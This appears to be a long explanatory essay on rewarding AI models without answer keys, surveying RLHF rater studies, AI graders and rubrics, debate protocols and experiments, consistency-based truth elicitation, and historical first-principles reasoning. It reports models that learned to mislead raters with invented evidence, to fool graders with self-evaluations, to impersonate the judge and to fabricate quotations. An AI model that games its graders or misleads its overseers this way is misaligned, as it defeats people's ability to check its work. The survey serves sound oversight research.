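On questions without an answer key, a developer has to base the reward on the judgement of a person or another AI model. Training then reinforces whatever that judge accepts, including wrong answers that look right.

### Raters who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this on tasks where they knew the right answers and their raters didn't (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it. The researchers compared each model before and after preference training, and tried two reward models for the reading task.

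| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the second row, the raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

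After training, the reading model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a rater wrote. Much of this came from the reward. Wen and colleagues had noticed that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and their remaining errors misled raters far less often.

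The models were small and the raters were rushed, so the figures may not apply to current systems. Many newer experiments use an AI judge instead of a human rater.

### AI graders and rubrics

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Even a panel of models from three different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong answers.

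Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the model's answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to about 1%. Zhou shows that a judge who really works independently, and accepts only an exact match, can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes itself. The judge here could solve about 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. For a judge who could solve only 40%, the limit would be 60%. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the questions where the judge most needs help, and the method requires answers short enough to match.

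For longer answers, developers often give an AI grader a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual score as

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all positive criteria

Rubrics add points for criteria an answer meets and subtract points for faults. Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug gives 4 points for naming a dangerous interaction and 1 point for each of six easier criteria, such as clear headings. An answer that leaves out the interaction can score 6 out of 10, the same as one that names it and meets two of the easier criteria. A model trained on this score may never learn to mention the interaction.

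Rubric scores have not worked well as rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that on questions unlike those in training, answer quality rose and then fell as training continued. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites models that learned to add long evaluations of their own work, which fooled the grader. Proposed fixes include scoring a random selection of the criteria at each step (*Rubric Dropout*) and correcting defective criteria before training starts (*RubricArmor*, 2026).

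These repairs make a rubric harder to exploit, but someone still has to know what a good answer contains.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to help a judge who can't evaluate an answer alone:

1. Two AI debaters, usually copies of one model, receive a question and each state an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other one.
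3. A judge, who may know much less than either debater, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes both debaters better at winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which a person asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of passports, but can evaluate each point once a debater raises it.

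The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who wants to win should tell the truth, because the opponent would expose a falsehood. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

They also proved that in an idealised version of the game, where the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can reach the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a modest amount of memory, but may need an astronomical amount of time. Without an opponent to criticise the proposed answer, the judge can handle only the smaller class NP.

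Counting prime numbers illustrates how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. Bob asks her to split the total between the numbers up to 50 and the rest. The true counts are 15 and 10, so if her figures add up to 26, at least one is false. Bob picks a false figure, Alice splits that range in half, and they continue. After at most seven splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If the range were a million times larger, they would need about 20 more splits.

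In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) also proved that, for problems debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But these results assume a judge who makes no mistakes on the final step, and Irving and colleagues describe their own theorem as an analogy for debates with human judges.

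### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knows which half contains the error, but a real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw.

Suppose Alice claims that an enormous number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into many ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. One of these claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which may be beyond both debaters. If Bob has to pick a false step to win, he will probably lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. (On this particular question, Bob could explain his test to the judge, but other questions may offer no such shortcut.)

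*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, now the prover, still breaks the argument into steps. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each step is true, and Alice can challenge any probability she thinks is too high or too low. Suppose one of Alice's 100 steps is false, but they all look alike. Bob can give each step a 99% probability, and since Alice can't find the false one either, she has no good challenge. If the steps were independent, the probability that all 100 are true would be only about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept her conclusion.

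The same arithmetic can count against an honest prover whose proof has 100 true steps that the estimator can't verify. The guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. An honest debater has to find an argument that doesn't depend on every step being certain, and some true claims may not have one.

### What debate does for judges

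The best-known success for debate is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Software marked quotations as verified if they appeared in the text. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy, as the theory would predict.

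However, the judges lacked only the story, and the debate gave them parts of it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

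Later studies tested claims that people already have opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The debaters received relevant sources to cite. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for the mainstream group (15.2 points against 4.7) because consultancy made that group less accurate.

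Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the special access to sources in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

All of the questions in this table had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%:

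| Study | Judges and questions | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People, hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models, hidden story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People, unfamiliar science | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

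(In the last two studies, the consultancy groups started at 61.4% and 51.3%, so consultancy slightly lowered their accuracy.)

Carro and colleagues' result is encouraging because the debaters had no hidden text to quote. But a judge who is right 57.6% of the time would still reward the wrong debater more than 40% of the time. Groups of people using weighted votes did better, at 65.3%. AI judges mostly did not benefit from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

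Debaters may also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. Speaking order mattered even more, with judges right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

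The study does not show how often trained debaters would use these tricks, because the researchers told the models to use them and kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge. But reinforcement learning could teach debaters a style that wins more often, even without such instructions.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged the solution. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique was about as useful as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish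 a rule, but the explanation is plausible because a judge gains nothing from a counterexample it doesn't check.

### Training the debaters

All of these experiments used debate to help a judge, but did not train the debaters through reinforcement learning on the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train them, on difficult mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

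When the researchers trained Alice without Bob, her reward kept rising but her accuracy eventually fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, this behaviour did not appear in late training and her accuracy held steady. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her using the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training with the answer key. The steady accuracy probably matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

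However, Bob did not become a truth-seeker. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and late in training he rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this also prevented him from fully explaining subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also cite a similar experiment in which training made the solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

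### From hidden stories to open questions

The story experiments don't show that debate finds the truth on open questions, because the stories contained the answers and the judge could trust the verified quotations. Mathematics has no hidden text, but a judge can still check a disputed step. On a question such as which theory of consciousness is right, both debaters might cite accurate evidence, make no identifiable mistake and still disagree. The judge would then have little basis for deciding except prior opinion and the debaters' style.

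The side that is right can also have the weaker case at the time of the debate. In a debate about Copernicus in 1543, the Church's debater could have argued that the stars should appear to shift over the year if the Earth moved round the Sun, and that nobody had seen them shift. The correct reply is that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible to the naked eye. But astronomers did not measure the shift until the 1830s, so in 1543 this reply would have sounded like an excuse. A careful judge could reasonably have ruled for the Church, and training on that verdict would have taught LatGPT that the Earth stands still.

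The debate would still have been useful if either side had misquoted an observation or made an arithmetic error, because the judge could have checked for those. Many bad arguments about philosophy and alignment contain such mistakes, and rewarding debaters for winning should discourage these mistakes if the judge checks for them.

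## Can a model's consistency with itself replace an answer key?

A developer without an answer key or a judge who can settle a question can still check a model's beliefs against one another. If a model gives a 70% chance that a theory of consciousness is right and a 70% chance that it is wrong, at least one figure must be too high, whatever the facts are. Software can detect this without any information about consciousness, so researchers have tried to build measures of truth-seeking, and even training labels, from consistency alone.

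### Predictable changes of mind

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance but expects to say 70% after she reads tomorrow's newspaper. She already has a reason to say 70%, so she should say it now. She can still expect to change her mind, as long as the possible changes average out to zero. If the news is equally likely to move her to 80% or to 40%, her average future belief is 60%, the same as her present one. Statisticians call this match between present belief and average future belief the martingale property, and anyone who updates correctly on evidence has it.

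He and colleagues turned it into a measure. They record a model's expressed belief before and after reasoning on many questions, then fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × first belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, the first belief doesn't help predict the change. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with beliefs that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a claim that starts at 90% gains on average 8 points more than a claim that starts at 10%.

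They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting events, judging opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views), and predicting from a paper's reviews whether a conference had accepted it. Each model reasoned step by step, either with no special instruction or with an instruction to doubt its own opinion or to argue only for it.

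The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. All three exceptions were paper reviews in which the model had to argue for its own opinion. The mean slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. For paper reviews, He and colleagues give 0.086, but they seem to have left out the minus signs when averaging. If we count the three negative slopes as negative, the mean is 0.057.

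Telling a model that it might be wrong barely helped. The mean slope was 0.072, compared with 0.075 with no instruction. When a model debated a copy of itself, none of the 18 slopes for forecasting differed significantly from zero, but 11 of the 18 for paper reviews did.

The best evidence that the slope matters comes from forecasting, where He and colleagues could compare the slope with Brier scores. Combinations of model and instruction with slopes further from zero made worse forecasts. On the trend line for step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponds to forecasts slightly better than always answering 50%, and a slope of 0.04 corresponds to forecasts worse than that.

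They found no such link for paper reviews, which they attribute to noise in the conference's decisions. They may be right, but forecasting is still the only domain where the measure has been validated. The slopes were steepest on r/ChangeMyView, which has no answer key to show whether steeper slopes accompany more error.

It is also somewhat unclear whose beliefs the score measures. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and was told to give its own probability estimates as an independent observer. A rising estimate could therefore mean that GPT-4o found the argument persuasive. Two human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4o on small samples (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they were doing the same task, so their agreement doesn't settle whose beliefs the score measures.

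### What the slope cannot distinguish

A model can get a perfect score without responding to evidence. If its beliefs never change, every change is zero and so the slope is zero, even though the model is as entrenched as possible in the ordinary sense of the word. A model that moved each belief up or down by 10 points on a coin toss would also average zero.

A positive slope can also have a harmless cause. Suppose a model's first answers are too cautious, so that each lies only 0.8 of the warranted distance from 50%, and its reasoning then corrects them:

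| Warranted belief | First answer | Change after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | +8 points |
| 70% | 66% | +4 points |
| 30% | 34% | −4 points |
| 10% | 18% | −8 points |

The first answers in the top and bottom rows differ by 64 points, and the changes differ by 16, so the slope is 16/64 = 0.25. This is steeper than any of the 54 slopes that He and colleagues measured, even though the reasoning improved every belief. The model violates the martingale property because each change was predictable from its first answer, but the problem is the first answers themselves, not a bias towards them.

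Excessive caution is unlikely to explain all of the forecasting results, because steeper slopes were associated with worse forecasts. On questions without an answer key, we can't tell correction from entrenchment by looking at the slope. He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective. A developer who did this would also need to reward the model for responding to evidence, since otherwise the easiest way to score well is to stop updating.

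### Labels that predict one another

The Martingale Score tracks one belief at a time, while *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that looks for agreement among many beliefs at once. The method uses no raters, unlike the preference training in another experiment Wen led, which taught models to mislead their raters.

It starts with a base model and a pile of claims that nobody has marked as true or false. Suppose the model reads that "7 + 5 = 12" is true and "9 + 4 = 14" is false. It can then predict quite confidently that "6 + 8 = 14" will be marked true, because arithmetical correctness accounts for the other two labels. If someone had assigned the labels at random, no concept would account for them and each would be hard to predict. Wen and colleagues therefore search for the labels with the highest mutual predictability:

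mutual predictability = sum over all claims of log P(label, given the claim and every other labelled claim)

P is the base model's probability. Marking every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the full score subtracts a penalty for each contradiction. The rules for contradictions are simple. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be true.

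A thousand claims have 2^1000 possible labellings, far too many to try, so the algorithm (Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM) builds up a good one gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent combinations of labels and chooses the one with the best score.
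4. It keeps the result if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the result only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. After many repetitions, developers train the model on the labels.

The test accuracies are surprisingly good:

| Task | Trained on the dataset's labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
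| Is this answer true? (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so the method can bring out an ability that human raters lack. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming.

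ICM can find only concepts already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and used ICM to pick the better of two poems. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connects a poem's quality with the sun. Their blog summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that ICM can't handle long inputs because it has to fit many examples into one prompt.

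A re-examination has made the results look less remarkable. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labeled ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, with contradictions removed, closed 83% to 100%. Much of the improvement seems to come from showing the model what kind of task it has, which doesn't require an elaborate search for coherence.

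They also found that the answer key had leaked into the test on misconceptions. One question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The consistency rule required answers to have the same label whenever their true labels matched, so the algorithm had to label these answers all true or all false. Since they contradict each other, only "all false" makes sense. The 90.9% in the table therefore depends partly on an answer key.

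Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on the two datasets they tried, even with the original code and settings. On helpfulness, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% as the search continued. A developer without an answer key wouldn't have known when to stop the search, as in debate training.

### Looking for truth inside the model

Earlier work searched for truth in a model's internal activity instead of its predictions. At each layer, a model represents text as a long list of numbers (4,096 in one small Llama model). If we multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, we get a single score for the text. A choice of weights is called a direction, and researchers hoped that some direction would give high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones.

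Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find this direction without labels. They gave a model each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and converted the two scores into probabilities, p and q. One of the two answers must be right, so p and q should add up to 1. Saying 0.5 every time would also satisfy this, so the method, Contrast-Consistent Search, penalises indecision as well:

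loss = (p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The loss is 0.25 when p and q are both 0.5, and 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features of a text other than truth would be this consistent when an answer is negated.

Many properties other than truth are also perfectly consistent. If the prompt mentions a character called Alice who has an opinion on every question, exactly one of "Yes" and "No" agrees with her each time, so "agrees with Alice" has a loss of zero, whether or not she knows anything. The same is true of any arbitrary choice of one answer per question. Ten questions allow 1,024 such choices, and only one of them is right on every question. In LatGPT, the method could just as well find "agrees with the Pope". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method did pick out a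 character's opinion instead of the right answer.

Even when Contrast-Consistent Search finds the right direction, its loss is the same whichever end is labelled true, so researchers use known answers to tell which end is which. ICM does better, despite its problems. Wen and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for Contrast-Consistent Search on the mathematics task and 53% on helpfulness, even after choosing its best layer and the better of the two ends.

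Later researchers have mostly used labelled statements to find the direction, which tests whether it exists but not whether anyone could find it without an answer key. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted directions to affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. This failed on all six topics, which included cities and inventors, in an old model, Llama-2-7B, but worked on all six in the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although they counted anything better than chance as success.

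The direction does seem to track more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published results with what a program could achieve from the words alone. Directions fitted to statements about cities classified negated statements about Spanish vocabulary with at least 96% accuracy, compared with 50% from the words alone. But directions fitted to statements that one number is larger than another did badly on statements that one is smaller. Accuracy was 55% in one model and 7% in another, where the classifications were almost always backwards.

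Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found reliable directions for recalled facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", but these broke down on statements that a model has to reason out, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in small models, a single direction captures less of the truth signal when the model lacks the relevant facts. Truth directions therefore work best on facts that a developer could look up, and there is little reason to expect one for a disputed question in philosophy.

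### When another feature is more prominent

All these methods depend on truth being the feature that best organises the model's labels or internal activity. This is likely on standard benchmarks, because a set of school mathematics solutions, for example, varies in few other interesting ways. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with more of this other variation. They tested Contrast-Consistent Search and a less compute-intensive relative of ICM, along with methods that train on easy labelled questions with the aim of generalising to hard ones.

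In one test, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation had a much smaller effect, presumably because it affects the model's processing less than someone's opinion does.

The failure was clearer with political statements. When the researchers asked for factual correctness, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. A developer under a rule requiring both truth and neutrality would most want to avoid this kind of error, and the labels would still look coherent.

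Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with claims about political values, which have no agreed answer. A good method would have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the values. The methods were about as confident about the values as about the mathematics, even when they judged the mathematics well.

These were medium-sized models without step-by-step reasoning, and some of the datasets were artificial. Still, the failures would be hard to notice in practice, because developers use such methods when they have no labels to check whether the method has found political leaning instead of truth.

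### Coherent and false

In philosophy, the coherence theory of justification holds that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs, not by resting on a foundation that needs no support. To fit together, the beliefs should be consistent and make each other more likely. Mutual predictability is a rough numerical version of this idea.

The old objection is that a false system can be perfectly coherent. A novelist can write a consistent history of an invented country, then write an equally consistent one in which the other side wins the war. LatGPT's Church texts form a similar system, in which a motionless Earth fits with scripture, the physics of the time and everyday observation. ICM would probably mark Copernicus's theory false, because that label is the easiest to predict from the others.

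Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, reply that the search for coherence starts from what a pretrained model has already learned. They define the coherence of a set of answers by the probability that the model gives to all of them together. An internally consistent conspiracy theory scores low because it conflicts with much of what the model has read. They also prove a result about using coherence to generalise from a few labelled examples. Under their assumptions, a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the right answers.

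This handles the example of the novelist well, because the invented country appears in no other book, but it handles LatGPT poorly, because the Church's answers fit best with church texts. The theorem makes coherence only as reliable as the text behind it. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training text and other such signals are enough to single out the truth. They add that conflict with new observations has usually exposed mistaken ideologies, but new observations come from outside the system.

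Their experiments also show that more coherence isn't always better. They repeatedly revised a small model's answers to school mathematics problems to make them more coherent. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to an average peak of 45.9%, then fell to 35.6%. The peak figure is exaggerated because it uses each run's best moment, chosen in hindsight.

Witnesses to a crime show when agreement is good evidence. Suppose there are ten suspects, and each of two witnesses has a 50% chance of naming the culprit and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If they don't influence each other, then in 36 such cases we should expect the following:

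- In 9 cases, both name the culprit.
- In 1 case, both name the same innocent person.
- In 26 cases, they name different people.

When the witnesses agree, they are therefore right nine times out of ten, although each is right only half the time. This holds only if they answer independently and do better than chance. If the second witness repeats the first, they are still right only half the time. If both guess at random among the ten, they are right one time in ten even when they agree.

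The same conditions help explain the experiments. Mistakes in mathematics tend to disagree with one another, like Krestnikov's random errors, so labels that fit together are likely to be correct. Political opinions and popular misconceptions are more like his consistent false rules, because people learn them from each other. They will support one another in a model that has absorbed them, but their agreement adds little evidence because they are not independent.

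Asking several models may not provide independent evidence either, since developers train them on much of the same text. This may help explain why Zhou's panel of AI graders so often agreed on wrong answers.

Contradiction between a model's answers is more informative than agreement. If a model asserts that only living things can be conscious, that a certain computer program is not alive, and that the program is conscious, at least one of these claims is false. We can know this without having a theory of consciousness or trusting the training text. A developer could therefore penalise contradictions on questions that have no answer key. They would also have to reward informative answers, or the model could avoid the penalty by saying nothing.

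## Should a truth-seeking model reason from first principles?

When a model's beliefs contradict one another, it can sometimes reason out which to give up. First-principles reasoning goes further by deducing new conclusions from a few basic premises. xAI has promoted Grok as a model that reasons this way.

One advantage of reasoning from first principles is that it can overturn an opinion nearly everyone holds, because the argument doesn't depend on how many people hold it. Another is that critics can inspect each step, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a faulty step or premise.

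### Galileo and Einstein

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo argued that Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster leads to a contradiction. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a small one at 4, and we tie them together. The small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall at less than 8. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should fall at more than 8. Galileo concluded that stones of the same material fall equally fast, and then argued that all bodies would do so in a vacuum.

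The argument refutes the idea that speed depends only on weight and rises with it, but it doesn't prove that all bodies fall at the same speed. Suppose speed depends on weight divided by resistance, as it roughly does for small bodies sinking through syrup. If the stones have weights of 8 and 4 and each has a resistance of 1, they fall at 8 and 4 as before. Tied together, they have a weight of 12 and a resistance of 2, so they fall at 6. The pair can therefore be heavier than the large stone and fall more slowly without contradiction.

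Charged bodies in an electric field accelerate at different rates depending on their ratio of charge to mass, so only experiments could show that gravity accelerates all bodies equally.

Einstein's theory of relativity (1905) is probably the most famous success of reasoning from principles. He started from the principles that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity and that light in empty space always travels at the same speed, however fast its source is moving.

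Textbooks often show what follows with an imaginary clock that ticks whenever a pulse of light crosses between two mirrors a distance L apart. For someone travelling with the clock, each crossing takes a time of L/c. Someone who sees the clock fly past sideways at speed v sees the light take a longer, slanted path. If the crossing takes time t for this observer, Pythagoras's theorem gives

(ct)² = L² + (vt)², so t = (L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

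A moving clock runs slow, and at 60% of the speed of light each tick takes 1.25 times as long. This contradicted what almost every physicist believed about time.

However, Einstein didn't regard his principles as self-evident. Near the start of his 1905 paper, he mentioned failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the medium that physicists thought carried light. He later described relativity as a theory whose starting points come from experience. His deduction was convincing largely because experiments already supported the premises.

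### Proofs that a computer can check

Deduction works best in mathematics, where a theorem only has to follow from agreed premises, called axioms. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

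*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running an independent checker on the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and intermediate results) that its main theorems depend on. The checker found no errors. A proof this long would deserve little trust without such a check, because even if each declaration independently had a 99.9999% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 23%.

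The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

1. The hypothesis as written in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is the one that mathematicians mean. Experts had vetted the wording carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
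4. Every step is valid. Several checkers confirmed this, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The first and third grounds concern the question rather than the reasoning, and they matter because it is easy to prove something weaker than intended. Rubinstein also found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude could not add a convenient assumption or prove an easier statement under the same name.

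Computers can check the proof much better than people can yet understand it. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's explanation for human readers is 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements but doesn't itself prove them.

Lean can check that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that a set of premises describes the physical world. A physicist could write a mistaken theory in Lean and correctly deduce its consequences.

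### Descartes and Kant

Descartes tried to deduce much of physics. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he argued that God, being unchanging, preserves the total quantity of motion in the universe, which Descartes measured as size times speed. From this and a few other assumptions he derived seven rules for collisions. According to one of them, a small body can never move a larger one that is at rest, no matter how fast the small one is moving.

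Suppose a 1 kg ball hits a stationary 2 kg ball at 10 metres per second. By Descartes' rule, the small ball bounces back at 10 metres per second and the large one stays put, so size times speed is 10 before and after. If the balls are perfectly elastic, the small one actually bounces back at about 3.3 metres per second and the large one moves off at about 6.7.

Descartes' false premise was that direction doesn't matter. If rightward motion is positive and leftward motion is negative, his rule changes the total from +10 to −10. In the real collision the total stays at +10, because 2 × 6.7 − 3.3 is about 10. Christiaan Huygens worked out the correct rules within a few decades.

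Anyone could have tested Descartes' rule with two balls and seen it fail. He answered that real bodies are never perfectly hard or isolated from their surroundings, and the French edition of 1647 adds that we should trust reason over the senses if the two seem to disagree. A danger of the method is that someone who is certain of the premises will look for ways to explain away the evidence against them.

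Kant made a subtler mistake. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he asked how we can be certain of geometry without measuring anything. He answered that space is the form in which the human mind arranges what it perceives, so everything we perceive must obey Euclid's geometry. In that geometry, the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees.

Around 1830, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky published a geometry that replaced Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. In Einstein's theory of gravity (1915), the geometry of physical space depends on the matter in it, and observations of starlight bending near the Sun supported the theory. Kant had assumed that the only geometry anyone of his time could picture was the only one possible. Some of his defenders reply that he meant space as we perceive it. But on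 that reading, his argument no longer provides the certainty about physics that made it so attractive.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

The physicist Lord Kelvin used better evidence than Descartes and still got the age of the Earth badly wrong. He assumed that the Earth began as molten rock at a uniform temperature, became solid, and had been cooling from the surface inwards ever since by slow conduction of heat through the rock.

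In *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007), Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter compare this to putting a hot roast turkey in a freezer. After 5 minutes the outer centimetre has cooled, and after 20 minutes the outer two. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so someone who found the turkey could measure this gradient and work out how long it had been there.

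For the Earth, the formula is

age = T² / (π × κ × G²)

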